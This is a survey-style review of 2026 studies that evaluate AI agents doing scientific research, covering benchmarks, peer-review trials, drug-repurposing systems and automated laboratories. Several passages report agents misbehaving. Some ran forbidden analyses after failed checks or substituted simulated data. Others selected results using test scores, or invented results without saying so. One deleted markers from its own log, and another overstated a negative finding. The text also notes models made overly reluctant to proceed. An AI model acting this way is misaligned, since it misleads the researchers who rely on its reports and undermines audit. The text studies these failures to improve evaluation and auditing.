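Across 13 models, agents chose correctly in 92 per cent of go decisions but in 19 per cent of no-go decisions. They had usually run the check. Agents correctly reported the failing value in 272 no-go decisions, but went on to the forbidden analysis in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failed check appears in the execution trace before the analysis it should have prevented.

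The 19 per cent comes from a strict rule that counts any forbidden calculation as an error, even if the agent leaves it out of its report. To find out how often the reports were wrong, Peng and colleagues had certified quality-improvement experts review a sample of them from 11 of the agents, without knowing which agent had written each one. The experts' verdicts imply that agents act on invalid evidence in their reports at 47 per cent of the no-go decisions reached, with an interval from 31 to 61 per cent. This figure is more useful to anyone who reads only the report, and it is still high. The interval is wide because the sample had only 40 no-go decisions from 12 cases.

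Telling agents that they may stop helped some of them. GPT-6 Astra's correct no-go decisions rose from 23 to 79 per cent, but its correct go decisions fell from 82 to 67 per cent. The other 12 models all stayed below 50 per cent on no-go decisions. In a smaller follow-up, stating the statistical rules explicitly raised DeepSeek-v4-pro's correct no-go decisions to 44 per cent with almost no loss on go decisions, but Astra's correct go decisions fell by 42 points. The same instruction can evidently make one model suitably careful and another too reluctant to proceed, so a meta-orchestrator that adds a stopping rule would need to test it both on data that justify a go decision and on data that don't.

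The benchmark also measured whether agents succeeded repeatedly over three attempts at each task. Depending on the model, they followed the whole correct route at least once on 23 to 37 per cent of tasks, and all three times on 10 to 29 per cent.

These rates may not carry over to science. Peng and colleagues built 16 further tasks on gene activity and on genetic association studies, which compare the DNA of people with and without a disease. Three GPT models made between 17 and 23 correct no-go decisions out of 24 when the instructions explained what follows from a failed check. When the instructions gave only the numerical thresholds, correct first attempts fell from 20 to 17 out of 24 for the three models together. The entire drop was in the association studies. Correct decisions fell from four out of six to none at the check for differences in ancestry between the two groups, which can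 create false associations. The sample is very small, but real datasets rarely come with an explanation of when to stop.

### Messy data and partial credit

*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) used tasks much closer to ordinary research. Its 98 tasks, chosen from 647 candidates, cover biology, chemistry, materials science and physics, with data from published papers or experts' own projects. Agents receive raw or imperfect data and must decide how to analyse them. The team tested nine models in 13 combinations with two agent programs, Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had the highest mean score, 57.38 out of 100, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code with 57.31.

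The choice of agent program made a large difference to scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 37.59 in Codex and 22.12 in Claude Code, while GLM-5.3-Flash scored 32.85 in Codex and 46.97 in Claude Code. The result of comparing an evolved workflow with a single agent therefore depends partly on which program runs the single agent.

Zhang and colleagues describe three recurring failures:

- Agents know the relevant science but follow the wrong procedure. One task called for identifying proteins from raw mass-spectrometry files. When the agent found that the files were missing, it built a simulated analysis from protein sequences and annotation tables.
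- They combine different kinds of evidence badly. To measure nanoparticles in a microscope image, an agent should find each particle by eye and then measure it from calibrated pixels. Some agents guessed the sizes by eye, and others relied on brightness alone and counted parts of the background as particles.
- They check whether the code ran instead of whether the result makes sense. One agent varied the settings of a quantum simulation to confirm that its answer was stable. Several changes produced almost identical values, which should have raised the suspicion that the settings had no effect at all.

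These cases come from a selection of traces, so they don't show how common each failure is, but they do suggest what a reliability test could include. For instance, the proteomics task would make a good no-go task, and the same task with the complete files could serve as the go version.

A mean score of 57 is an average that includes partial credit, not the percentage of tasks the agent solved. In one published example, the agent has to choose which of five explanations best fits data on a catalyst's stability. Only 5 of the 100 points are specifically for choosing correctly. Most of the rest are for auditing the data, reproducing numerical values and documenting the reasoning. Partial credit helps to diagnose failures, but an agent could earn a respectable score despite reaching the wrong conclusion.

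The judge was GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which also came first. Each model's identity was hidden during grading, but the judge could still have favoured a familiar style. Even without such bias, a lead of 0.07 points would be meaningless. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of long tasks limited repetition. A benchmark could turn such scores into an all-of-*k* figure by setting a pass mark and counting the tasks on which all *k* runs reach it.

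### Accurate predictions without an explanation

A system could pass all these tests and still contribute little to science, because a reliable answer need not explain anything. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests for explanations directly. Its 26 problems come from neuroscience, astrophysics, plasma physics, geophysics, computer science and chemistry. Each gives the agent a puzzling observation and an environment for experiments, usually a simulator. Within four hours, the agent must submit a mechanism, both as a written explanation and as a program that makes predictions.

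The program's accuracy on held-out data gives one score. Two model judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then answer 306 yes-or-no questions about what the mechanism explains. For a problem on Antarctic ice shelves, for example, they judge whether the mechanism explains why ice deforms differently when squeezed than when stretched. They also check whether each mechanism is consistent with basic facts of the field.

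| | Predictive accuracy | Insight score | Problems failing the basic checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.4% | 42.4% | 15 of 26 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 29.4% | 10 of 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 42.9% | 36.2% | 15 of 26 |
| Human reference | 48.8% | 69.7% | 0 of 26 |

The other four models scored lower than Fable on both measures. Astra predicted better than Opus 5 but explained less, so prediction and insight are at least partly separate abilities. In one neuroscience problem, an agent adjusted the strengths of connections between nerve cells until the output matched the target, then presented the fitted result as a mechanism. An evolving system that uses predictive accuracy as its evaluator would encourage this behavior.

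The gap between agents and human scientists is probably real but hard to measure. Agents are compared with existing research on each problem, which had no four-hour limit, and many of the questions draw on that research. An agent would get no credit for a different but valuable insight. On the other hand, the judges may be too generous. A fusion expert thought Fable's work on a reactor problem was closer to that of a master's student than a researcher. The judges could also run their own experiments with the submitted mechanism. Without the simulator, they credited Fable with only 22.7 per cent of the insights, so nearly half of its score depended on what the judges worked out themselves.

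Giving Fable the questions in advance raised the insight part of its combined score by 32.5 points on one problem and 15.8 on another. Scientists don't start with such a list, and a system that evolved using one could learn to answer its questions without getting better at finding new ones. A benchmark therefore needs to keep the questions hidden during the search.

### What a study of an evolving system should report

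Readers also need enough detail to repeat the work. Pham and Hy (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation*, separate showing that a workflow ran from recording enough for someone else to replay it: inputs, parameters, software versions, intermediate files and traces. A replayable workflow can still be scientifically wrong, but an outsider can then find the mistake. A study of a self-evolving system should report at least the following:

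1. Results on held-out tasks, which played no part in the search or in filling the memory. These should include reworded instructions and harmless changes to the files.
2. Several complete searches from different random seeds, and several runs of each final workflow. Five of each is an arbitrary but affordable minimum. The study should publish the outcome of every run, so that others can calculate all-of-*k* success and compare systems task by task.
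3. The cost of the search and the cost of running the final workflow, as separate figures, next to the results of a single agent with the same total budget.
4. Correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions as three separate counts. Some tasks should have data that can't support a conclusion, each paired with a version that can.
5. The frozen final workflow from every search, with its instructions, tools, model versions and a copy of the memory it used.

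## Do the findings hold up when scientists check them?

Some predictions from agent systems have held up in tests on living cells, but experts who graded two complete studies by an agent in 2026 rejected both. People designed the procedure in all of these projects. The systems could change their hypotheses and experiments, but they didn't rewrite their own workflow as Mimosa does. These results therefore help readers judge how far to trust agents' research in general, but they don't show whether an evolved workflow would have done better.

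### An agent takes on two unpublished questions

A fair test of research ability needs a question whose answer the agent can't look up and a grader who knows the subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used the central questions of two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and not yet public. An agent wrote a manuscript on each question, and the original authors graded it as if reviewing for a conference. The team calls this a shadow evaluation.

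One question was how language models' personas are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to build a tool that detects when the data fed to a tabular foundation model (a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables) have drifted from its training data.

Claude Opus 4.8 ran both projects through an agent program called OpenClaw. Each project had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for rented graphics processors and access to the open web. The agent could start subagents, have one review the draft, and send the draft to three outside AI reviewing tools. During the runs, the team intervened only to repair a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable rewrite.

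The engineering went well. The agents surveyed the literature, debugged the processors, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the personas paper scored 2 out of 6, a reject, and the detector paper scored 1, a strong reject.

### Why the authors said no

In the detector project, the agent considered six approaches and gave up on all of them within fourteen hours, after small tests on data with artificial shifts. It had 110 hours left but never revised its approach, and it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, said it was "a huge leap" to conclude from a few failed signals that there were no usable ones.

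The personas agent planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods. It ended the comparison after five hours, when the first method gave some positive results, and dropped the other two. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, found the experimental choices bizarre and thought the results reflected decisions made after the fact. Both reviewers said the writing was almost impenetrable.

The AI reviews had already raised many of these criticisms. Across fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave fatal objections about the same weight as trivial ones. Self-evolving systems depend on turning criticism into better designs, but here the designs hardly improved even though the criticism was largely right, so accurate criticism isn't enough. Kirgis and colleagues also concede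 that the reviewer may not have been a good evaluator, because one that rejects everything would have given the same verdicts.

The team also tried something close to workflow evolution. After two pilot runs, they gave the logs to Claude Fable 5 and asked it to improve the agents' setup. Fable made sweeping changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems. This was one attempt, but a meta-orchestrator does much the same job.

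The agents did report their failures honestly, and Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that they had misrepresented data to support a more attractive conclusion. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to double-check their work, caught every case.

### What two rejections can show

If an agent's papers succeed with probability *p*, two in a row will fail with probability (1 − *p*)². That falls below 5 per cent only when *p* exceeds

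1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78,

so the count alone rules out very little. The content of the reviews is more informative. Both papers fell far below the bar, and for similar reasons.

The graders may have been harsher because they knew that an agent had written the papers and because each had already answered the question in a different way. The original authors also spent months on their studies, while the agents spent six days. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped, since both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. The agents also had no option to report failure, which may have led the detector agent to overstate its negative result.

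A rerun of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex program, makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the earlier problems. GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget in just over two days and found a dataset with a real shift, which was an improvement, but it still ran experiments that were too small and made no new contribution. These results don't show how agents would do on more incremental questions. The team plans to test newer models.

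### One workshop paper out of three

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, published in *Nature*, that one paper by The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's system, passed peer review at an ICLR conference workshop. The system works through four set stages: a first prototype, tuning, the main experiments and ablations. Within each stage it searches a tree of possible experiments, so it revises the experiments but not the procedure.

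The team submitted three papers. The reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper, which reported a negative result, scored 6, 7 and 6. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it if the team had not withdrawn it, as agreed beforehand. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

The workshop accepted 70 per cent of its submissions. If three papers each had that chance, at least one would be accepted about 97 per cent of the time, so one acceptance out of three doesn't indicate unusual quality. People had also picked the most promising outputs at every stage and checked that the code did what the paper described. Lu and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same three papers without this filtering, alongside others and at greater cost, but readers can't tell what share of its whole output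 would have passed review. The team's own researchers judged that none of the three met the standard of the main conference.

Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer, and used its scores to argue that the system's papers improve as language models do. On ICLR papers from 2025, the reviewer's balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers, was 66 per cent. Human reviewers got the same figure in an experiment where two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, but they turned down more of the good papers. The automated reviewer was more lenient, approving 52 per cent of the papers that the conference had rejected, against 17 per cent for the humans. That makes it risky to use as a filter for a system that can produce papers in bulk.

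### Drug candidates in cell cultures

The evidence is stronger for two multi-agent systems that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, because people tested the systems' ideas on living cells. Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse, is a workflow of three agents. Crow searches the literature, Falcon evaluates candidate drugs and Finch analyses data. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes how Robin looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

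Robin proposed helping a layer of cells in the retina to engulf more material, a process called phagocytosis. People tested ten of its suggested molecules, and Finch's analysis showed that one of them, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. Robin then proposed an experiment on gene activity, which pointed to a pump that moves fats out of the cells. A second round of candidates included a better one, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma. According to Rodriques and colleagues, Robin chose the hypotheses and experiments and analysed the data, while people did all the laboratory work.

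Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist uses specialised agents, built on Gemini 2.0, to propose and refine hypotheses. According to Nature Asia's summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), Co-Scientist suggested drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, found drug targets for liver fibrosis (scarring of the liver) and uncovered genetic mechanisms behind antimicrobial resistance.

| Claim | What people did | Test |
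|---|---|---|
| Robin: ripasudil for macular degeneration | Ran every experiment | Robin's developers measured phagocytosis in cell cultures |
| Co-Scientist: drugs for leukaemia | Chose five of the 30 top proposals | Three of the five killed leukaemia cells |
| Co-Scientist: drugs for liver fibrosis | Wrote the prompt and ran the experiments | Two of three reduced fibrosis in human liver cells |
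| Co-Scientist: how microbes become resistant | Posed the question | The answer matched one that researchers had confirmed but not yet published |

The match on resistance had the most independent test, because other scientists had done the experiments before they saw the system's answer. This resembles a shadow evaluation, but it is a single case, and earlier papers can contain clues to an unpublished result.

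The fibrosis study included a comparison with a human expert. Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two drugs himself, based on their prominence in the fibrosis literature, and neither showed any benefit, according to Google DeepMind (2026). His team told PsyPost, a science news site, that Co-Scientist's data came from a single prompt. Two successes out of three against none out of two sounds decisive. But if exactly two of the five drugs work, and chance decides who picked them, both will fall among the system's three with probability

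3/10 = 30 per cent.

Peltz's team also worked with Google on the study, and FutureHouse tested Robin's suggestions itself. The cell-culture experiments are real tests, because their results don't depend on how persuasive a hypothesis sounds, but they would be more convincing if a laboratory unconnected to the developers repeated them. Nature Asia notes that both groups' treatments still need preclinical and clinical trials.

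It is less clear how original the ideas are. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that FutureHouse knew of no earlier proposal to use drugs of ripasudil's type for dry macular degeneration, but conceded that its own was not yet a bold leap. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both papers as largely straightforward claims that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Such hypotheses suit an agent because a well-defined experiment can settle them. In the projects that Kirgis and colleagues set, the agent had to work out for itself what evidence would answer the question, and it failed to do so.

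### Four ways to look sound and be wrong

Findings from a study done entirely on a computer aren't tested against physical experiments, such as those on cell cultures. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems for mistakes that a reader of the finished paper could easily miss. The systems were Agent Laboratory, which follows fixed steps from literature review to written report, and the second version of the AI Scientist. Their task was to work out the hidden rule behind sequences of coloured shapes, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth shape is red". The researchers invented this task so that no model could have seen the answers in training.

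Choosing a convenient benchmark is the simplest of these mistakes. For example, a toxicity predictor looks excellent on a dataset where nearly every method scores 95 per cent. Luo and colleagues gave Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist 20 datasets of graded difficulty with meaningless names and asked each system to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist spread its choices evenly over five levels of difficulty, but when the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, the share from the easiest level rose from 18 to 47 per cent.

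Leaked test data inflate a score, as the near-copied compounds did in the earlier toxicity example. To detect leaks, the team flipped 20 or 30 per cent of the test labels at random, so even the true rule could score only 80 or 70 per cent. Neither system looked at the test set. But the AI Scientist scored above the limit in five of 20 runs, including three with perfect scores, because it had used only part of the supplied data or made up its own. Its papers sometimes didn't mention this.

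A metric can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. If 95 per cent of compounds are harmless, a model that labels all of them harmless is 95 per cent accurate but never finds a toxic one. Luo and colleagues defined two equally valid metrics and arranged the data so that one would give better-looking scores than the other. They found no evidence that the systems deliberately chose the flattering one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended on the order in which the prompt listed the metrics. When the metric based on shapes came first, the system reported only that one in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist replaced both metrics with others in 16 of 40 runs.

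Reporting only the best run can make a chance result look like a discovery. If 20 useless treatments each have a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, at least one will do so about 64 per cent of the time. Luo and colleagues gave each system five of its own experiments to choose from, ranked by their results on training and validation data. They then reversed the test scores, so that the worst experiment had the best test score. The AI Scientist never chose the worst experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the figure rose from 1 to 10 per cent. Both systems were using test scores to choose what to report. A workflow search can keep a lucky candidate in a similar way, and readers who see only the winner cannot correct for this selection.

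### What logs and code reveal

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an auditor could spot these mistakes. For each of the four, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the flaw, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash judge whether each project was flawed. Given only the paper, it was right 51 per cent of the time, no better than chance. Adding the logs and code raised its accuracy to 74 per cent. It then caught 78 per cent of the flawed projects but also wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the sound ones.

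Accuracy rose most for leaked data, from 45.5 to 80 per cent. This probably overstates what an auditor could do in practice. The systems hadn't leaked data on their own, so the team planted leaks in the code and edited the logs to match, which guaranteed that every leak left a trace. The auditor was a small language model, and human experts might do better or worse.

The team recommends that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. Few systems seem ready for this. Pham and Hy reviewed 109 agent systems in biology and found that planning and tool use had advanced faster than outside validation and the record-keeping needed to replay an analysis.

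### Auditing a workflow that keeps changing

A self-evolving system makes the audit harder because there is no single procedure to inspect. Suppose a system tries ten versions of a gene-activity analysis on the same patients, and the published result comes from version 7. An auditor would need four things:

1. Version 7 itself, frozen in the way the previous chapter recommends. If only version 10 survives, the auditor could spend days looking for an error in code that had nothing to do with the result.
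2. The nine other versions and their results. If version 7 found an effect with *p* = 0.03, the simplest correction for ten attempts multiplies this by ten, giving 0.30. That correction is too strict when the versions resemble one another, but without the number of attempts the auditor can't make any correction. The rejected versions also show whether the system dropped them because they crashed or because they found no effect.
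3. The full trace of version 7, including which samples it removed and when it read the test data. Pham and Hy distinguish such a trace from a system's working memory, since a system can keep track of its own progress and still show outsiders very little. The agents must also be unable to edit the trace. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agent that deleted the markers from its log shows why.
4. A rerun of version 7, first on the same data and then on new data. The first rerun shows whether the recorded steps produce the reported number. It can't expose a leak, because the same leak will inflate the score again, whereas new data can.

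An exact rerun may soon become impossible if the workflow uses a commercial model. Luo and colleagues had to replace the AI Scientist's coding model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because Anthropic had retired it. Saving the model's outputs helps because an auditor can then rerun the agent-written code without calling the model.

### A log that someone can finish reading

A complete log may be too long to check. In the GPT-4o run from the Mimosa tests, the agent's input had reached about 50,000 tokens by step 184, or roughly 37,000 words, which would take three hours to read at 200 words a minute. At that length, the ten runs of a full Mimosa search would take about 30 hours. Kirgis and colleagues went through the raw model calls and all the committed code in their study, but they had only a handful of runs. They still warn that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily than others.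 One agent's repository had a single script that reproduced every result, along with a sprawling set of folders.

Reading a random sample of the log is a poor way to check it. If one faulty step among 184 ruins the result, an auditor who reads 20 of them has an 11 per cent chance of seeing it. An index would help more. It could link each number in the paper to the version, script and data file used to produce it, and list every use of the test data, removal of samples, change of metric and abandoned run. The four mistakes would show up in these entries, which a person could check without reading the rest of the log.

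People could also use a language model to choose which studies to read first. If 10 out of 100 studies were flawed, a model with the rates that Luo and colleagues measured would flag about 8 of the flawed studies and 27 of the sound ones. People would then read 35 studies instead of 100, but about three-quarters of those would be sound, and about two flawed studies would go unread.

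## What happens when the agents control laboratory equipment?

Agents that control laboratory equipment have changed their experiments in response to measurements, but there is little evidence yet that new measurements have changed the agents' workflow. AutoDNA, a laboratory in Shanghai, used each round of results to improve a reaction that builds DNA. After one of its predictions about yeast failed, a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden made another that held up. EnzymeRSI does rewrite its own workflow, but it chose its revisions by testing them on archived data.

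### Fewer attempts and noisier answers

A workflow that Mimosa rejects costs a little money, but its input files can be reused. If a robot in the drug study dissolves the only sample of a compound in the wrong solvent, someone has to make the compound again, which may take days. A laboratory can rarely make ten attempts at every task, so it needs more information from each one, but it usually gets less because repeated measurements of the same thing differ.

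*EnzymeRSI* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the light from variants of luciferase, an enzyme that makes some sea creatures glow. Each plate had three wells of the unaltered enzyme for comparison. These should have given the same reading, but their standard deviation was 25.6 to 65.6 per cent of their average, depending on the plate. On one plate, leaving out a single comparison well multiplied every variant's relative brightness by between 0.84 and 1.61, depending on which well was omitted.

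To detect a difference *δ* four times out of five, when repeated measurements have a standard deviation *σ*, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16*σ*²/*δ*²

measurements. If *σ* is 45 per cent and a variant is 50 per cent brighter than the original, *n* is about 13. A standard plate has 96 wells, enough for the original enzyme and six variants at 13 wells each. With three wells each, the plate holds 31 variants, but many of the apparent winners will be lucky.

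Some errors leave no trace in the software. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, gradual drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the problems of biological experiments. For example, if a pipette draws up an air bubble, it delivers too little liquid, but the log still records a completed transfer. EnzymeRSI's design therefore calls for two records. A "receipt" shows only that a command returned success, and a separate measurement has to show what happened in the tube. The design also distinguishes a valid reading of low activity from a failed run, because the system could otherwise mistake a pipetting error for a poor enzyme.

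### From a prompt to a measurement

AutoDNA runs experiments on DNA and RNA at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *Nature* published the work on 4 November 2026, according to the Japanese news report *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか* (中村, 2026). *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version in detail.

Six agents share the work. A planner writes the procedure, a literature agent finds published methods, a reagent agent rules out procedures that need missing chemicals, and a hypothesis agent suggests improvements. A programming agent then writes the instrument code, and an execution agent schedules it, runs it and checks the results.

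In the simplest demonstration, a user asked for a test based on recombinase polymerase amplification, a method that copies a particular genetic sequence at a constant temperature. A fluorescent signal rises as the copies accumulate. The user told the system to read the signal every five minutes and count any reading above 3,000 as positive.

1. The planner wrote a protocol with three steps: mix the reagents, incubate them and measure the fluorescence.
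2. The programming agent turned the protocol into code. It had descriptions of what each instrument can do, which it had extracted from the manuals as small commands called "atomic services". One command sets the temperature of the thermal cycler, for example, and another starts it. Without these descriptions, the agent could write only "incubate", which no instrument understands. With them, it set the cycler to 39 degrees and had a robotic arm carry the tubes. It also told the arm to close the lids, which prevents evaporation, although the user had not mentioned lids.
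3. The same agent checked its program against the instrument descriptions. It had left out a transfer of reagents, so it added one.
4. The instruments ran the program, and the planner reported five of the eight samples as positive. Tests by hand gave the same verdicts.

The missing transfer would have been easy to overlook because the program would still have finished normally. The cycler would have heated empty wells and the fluorometer would have read them. The readings would presumably have stayed below 3,000, so AutoDNA would have reported eight negative samples. A positive control (a sample known to contain the sequence) would also have come out negative, revealing the mistake. It would reveal a spoiled reagent too, which the programming agent couldn't detect by checking its code.

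### Choosing the next experiment

AutoDNA needed only one round for this test. It used several to improve enzymatic DNA synthesis, which builds a strand one letter at a time. In each cycle, an enzyme adds a letter with a chemical cap that stops more letters from attaching, and another reaction then removes the cap. If a share *y* of the strands gains the right letter in each cycle, a share *y*ⁿ is correct after *n* cycles. A yield of 97.7 per cent per letter gives about 83 per cent correct strands at eight letters, but only about 10 per cent at a hundred.

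The user asked for the highest possible yield and, as a second priority, a short reaction. The literature and hypothesis agents suggested changes, and the planner chose the next step based on the measured yields.

| Change | Yield per letter |
|---|---|
| Wash with a lysis buffer | 93.00% |
| Wash with a different buffer (B&W) | 93.98% |
| Add a surfactant, Tween-20 | 94.20% |
| Add more cobalt chloride, which helps the enzyme work | 96.23% |
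| Add more enzyme and more capped letters | 98.01% |
| Shorten the reaction | 97.79% |

Wu and colleagues consider the result comparable to what human experts achieved. The increases in cobalt, enzyme and letters are large enough to be convincing. The last decision looks weaker, because the planner stopped trying to shorten the reaction after the yield fell by 0.22 points. When the team later sequenced its product, the share of correct letters varied from 94.25 to 98.89 per cent between positions in the strand. That drop in yield could easily be noise, in which case AutoDNA rejected a faster reaction that worked equally well. Repeating the last two conditions a few times would have helped to show whether the drop was real.

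Running small experiments in parallel allows a much wider search, as work by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks shows. GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them in two months, according to Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports a 40 per cent lower cost per gram of protein than the best earlier method, with 27 per cent more protein per litre. If both figures use the same baseline, a litre of the mixture cost 0.60 × 1.27 ≈ 0.76 times as much as before, so the saving came from cheaper ingredients as well as higher output. People supplied the question and the constraints, according to Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments*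 (2026).

### A week to store one sentence

In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA wrote a 46-byte sentence into DNA and read it back. The planner split the sentence across 78 eight-letter strands, each with four letters for its position, three for data and one for error correction. The cycle took 162.9 hours and used 25 instruments in 9,365 steps. AutoDNA recovered the sentence exactly, and Wu and colleagues report that people only refilled reagents during the run.

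For the writing stage, AutoDNA retrieved the synthesis procedure it had developed earlier for a different task, and a physical result confirmed that the procedure worked. The test doesn't show how much time this reuse saved, because no run started without the saved procedure.

If any failed step would ruin the run, a 90 per cent chance of success would require each step to fail no more than once in about 89,000 attempts, since 0.9 = (1 − *f*)⁹³⁶⁵ gives *f* ≈ 0.000011. The real requirement is looser, partly because each strand exists in many copies, so a few faulty molecules don't matter. But one successful run rules out only success rates below 5 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

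According to 中村, the published version used 11,382 instrument operations for its storage run and again recovered the data without error. Freedom Bunker's *China's New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026) lists this along with three other demonstrations, in which AutoDNA matched expert yields in DNA synthesis, ran concurrent protocols 3.2 times faster, and identified and validated KRAS G13D, a cancer mutation detected in a clinic. The system can operate more than 20 types of equipment, but people still restock reagents and service the machines.

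In the earlier version, merging similar synthesis procedures cut the time from 1,434.7 to 398.7 minutes, a factor of 3.6, compared with running them one after another. A technician with a multichannel pipette would also fill several tubes at once, so AutoDNA's advantage over a well-organised person is probably smaller. In a separate test with three users' experiments, the total time fell from 472.7 to 303.9 minutes. One of these experiments needed a heater that was in use, so the programming agent rewrote its code to use a thermal cycler instead.

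### Failed predictions in yeast

AutoDNA's demonstrations had clear targets, such as a high yield or a recovered sentence. *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge* (Brunnsåker, Gower, Naval et al., 2026, *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*) describes the Chalmers system, which looked for unknown interactions between chemicals in baker's yeast. Ross King, the study's senior author, also led the work on Adam, a robot scientist that studied the same organism in 2009.

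The system used logic programs as well as a language model to produce its hypotheses. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*, it started with about 60,000 structured facts about yeast. Inductive logic programming, a method that finds explicit rules that people can read and understand, then produced 735 small logic programs from these facts. An example on a poster by Brunnsåker matches cases of increased resistance to aspirin in a nitrogen-rich medium.

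Combining these programs with measurements of substances inside yeast cells gave 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids. A language model then designed experiments and wrote instructions for the laboratory's machines. The researchers selected hypotheses about five of the amino acids for testing. Because people made the selection, the results don't show what share of the 1,933 hypotheses is true.

Several predictions failed, some of them only in part:

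- Arginine did not rescue yeast from lithium, as the system had predicted.
- Glutamate made yeast more sensitive to spermine, but it did not build up inside the cells as expected. The explanation was therefore at least partly wrong, and another substance may be responsible.
- Glutamate did not protect yeast from formic acid by the predicted mechanism.

Tests like these need cultures with each substance alone and cultures with both. Suppose caffeine alone reduces growth to 60 per cent of normal and arginine alone reduces it to 90 per cent. If the two act independently, growth with both should be 0.60 × 0.90 = 54 per cent of normal, and only a clearly lower figure suggests an interaction. Without the arginine-only cultures, a general effect of adding an amino acid could be mistaken for a specific effect on caffeine-treated cells. In the Chalmers experiments, arginine and caffeine together reduced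 growth more than their separate effects would predict.

After the failure with formic acid, the researchers fed the new measurements of the cells' contents back into the system, and a regression model ranked the compounds that might explain resistance. It identified aminoadipate, a substance involved in making lysine, as a candidate. In a new experiment, growth under formic acid rose by about 7 per cent for each additional millimole per litre of aminoadipate. This tested the explanation on new data, which matters because an explanation will nearly always fit the data that suggested it.

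A database stored both failures and successes. When the system later proposed that proline would help yeast resist formic acid, it found that an earlier experiment had used proline as a control. Those measurements contradicted the idea, so the system gave it a lower priority without using any more yeast. People still moved sample plates between workstations, refilled supplies and set the scientific scope and safety limits.

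### Do new measurements change the system itself?

In AutoDNA and the Chalmers study, measurements changed the next experiment, while the agents and their roles stayed much the same. EnzymeRSI, built by the Chinese company Genoria AI to design enzymes, aims to change the procedure as well. Its outer loop revises the prompts, tools, subagents and order of steps, and its inner loop develops new prediction algorithms when the existing ones are the bottleneck.

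In each round, EnzymeRSI's outer loop changes one part of the workflow and compares the new version with the current one at the same budget. The score is the rank correlation between predictions and measurements for variants of enzymes and other proteins. EnzymeRSI keeps a change if the correlation rises by at least 0.001. Over 196 rounds on five datasets, it made 142 comparisons and adopted 12 changes, and the correlation rose by 0.044 on average.

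All five datasets contain measurements that other laboratories had already made. For one, the system ranks 3,761 variants of the protein CD19 by how well an antibody recognises them. The correlation rose from 0.314 to 0.335, mostly because of one change in how the system read the variants. Hou and colleagues point out that they measured these gains on data the system could use while revising itself. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear on other proteins.

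The inner loop also learned from existing data. It raised the correlation between predicted and measured protein stability from 0.804 to 0.849, the best result among the systems compared.

The new laboratory work tested EnzymeRSI's choices but did not revise its workflow. EnzymeRSI nominated 40 changes to luciferase before the laboratory tests. Eight were components of a known improved version. Of the other 32, 16 made the enzyme brighter than the original, including 10 that made it at least twice as bright. These results are promising, though EnzymeRSI could draw on published measurements of some changes. Three nominations rested on inference alone, and all three made the enzyme brighter on average. The comparison wells were noisy, however, and of the three, only S287M stayed above twice the original's brightness whichever well the team left out.

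EnzymeRSI was much worse at ranking its own nominations. Its ranking had a correlation of only 0.175 with the measured ranking, and with 40 candidates, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than a quarter of the time. A laboratory that could test only five candidates might have done as well with any five from the list as with the top five. Hou and colleagues cite the weak ranking as a reason to run the inner loop, but they have not yet run it.

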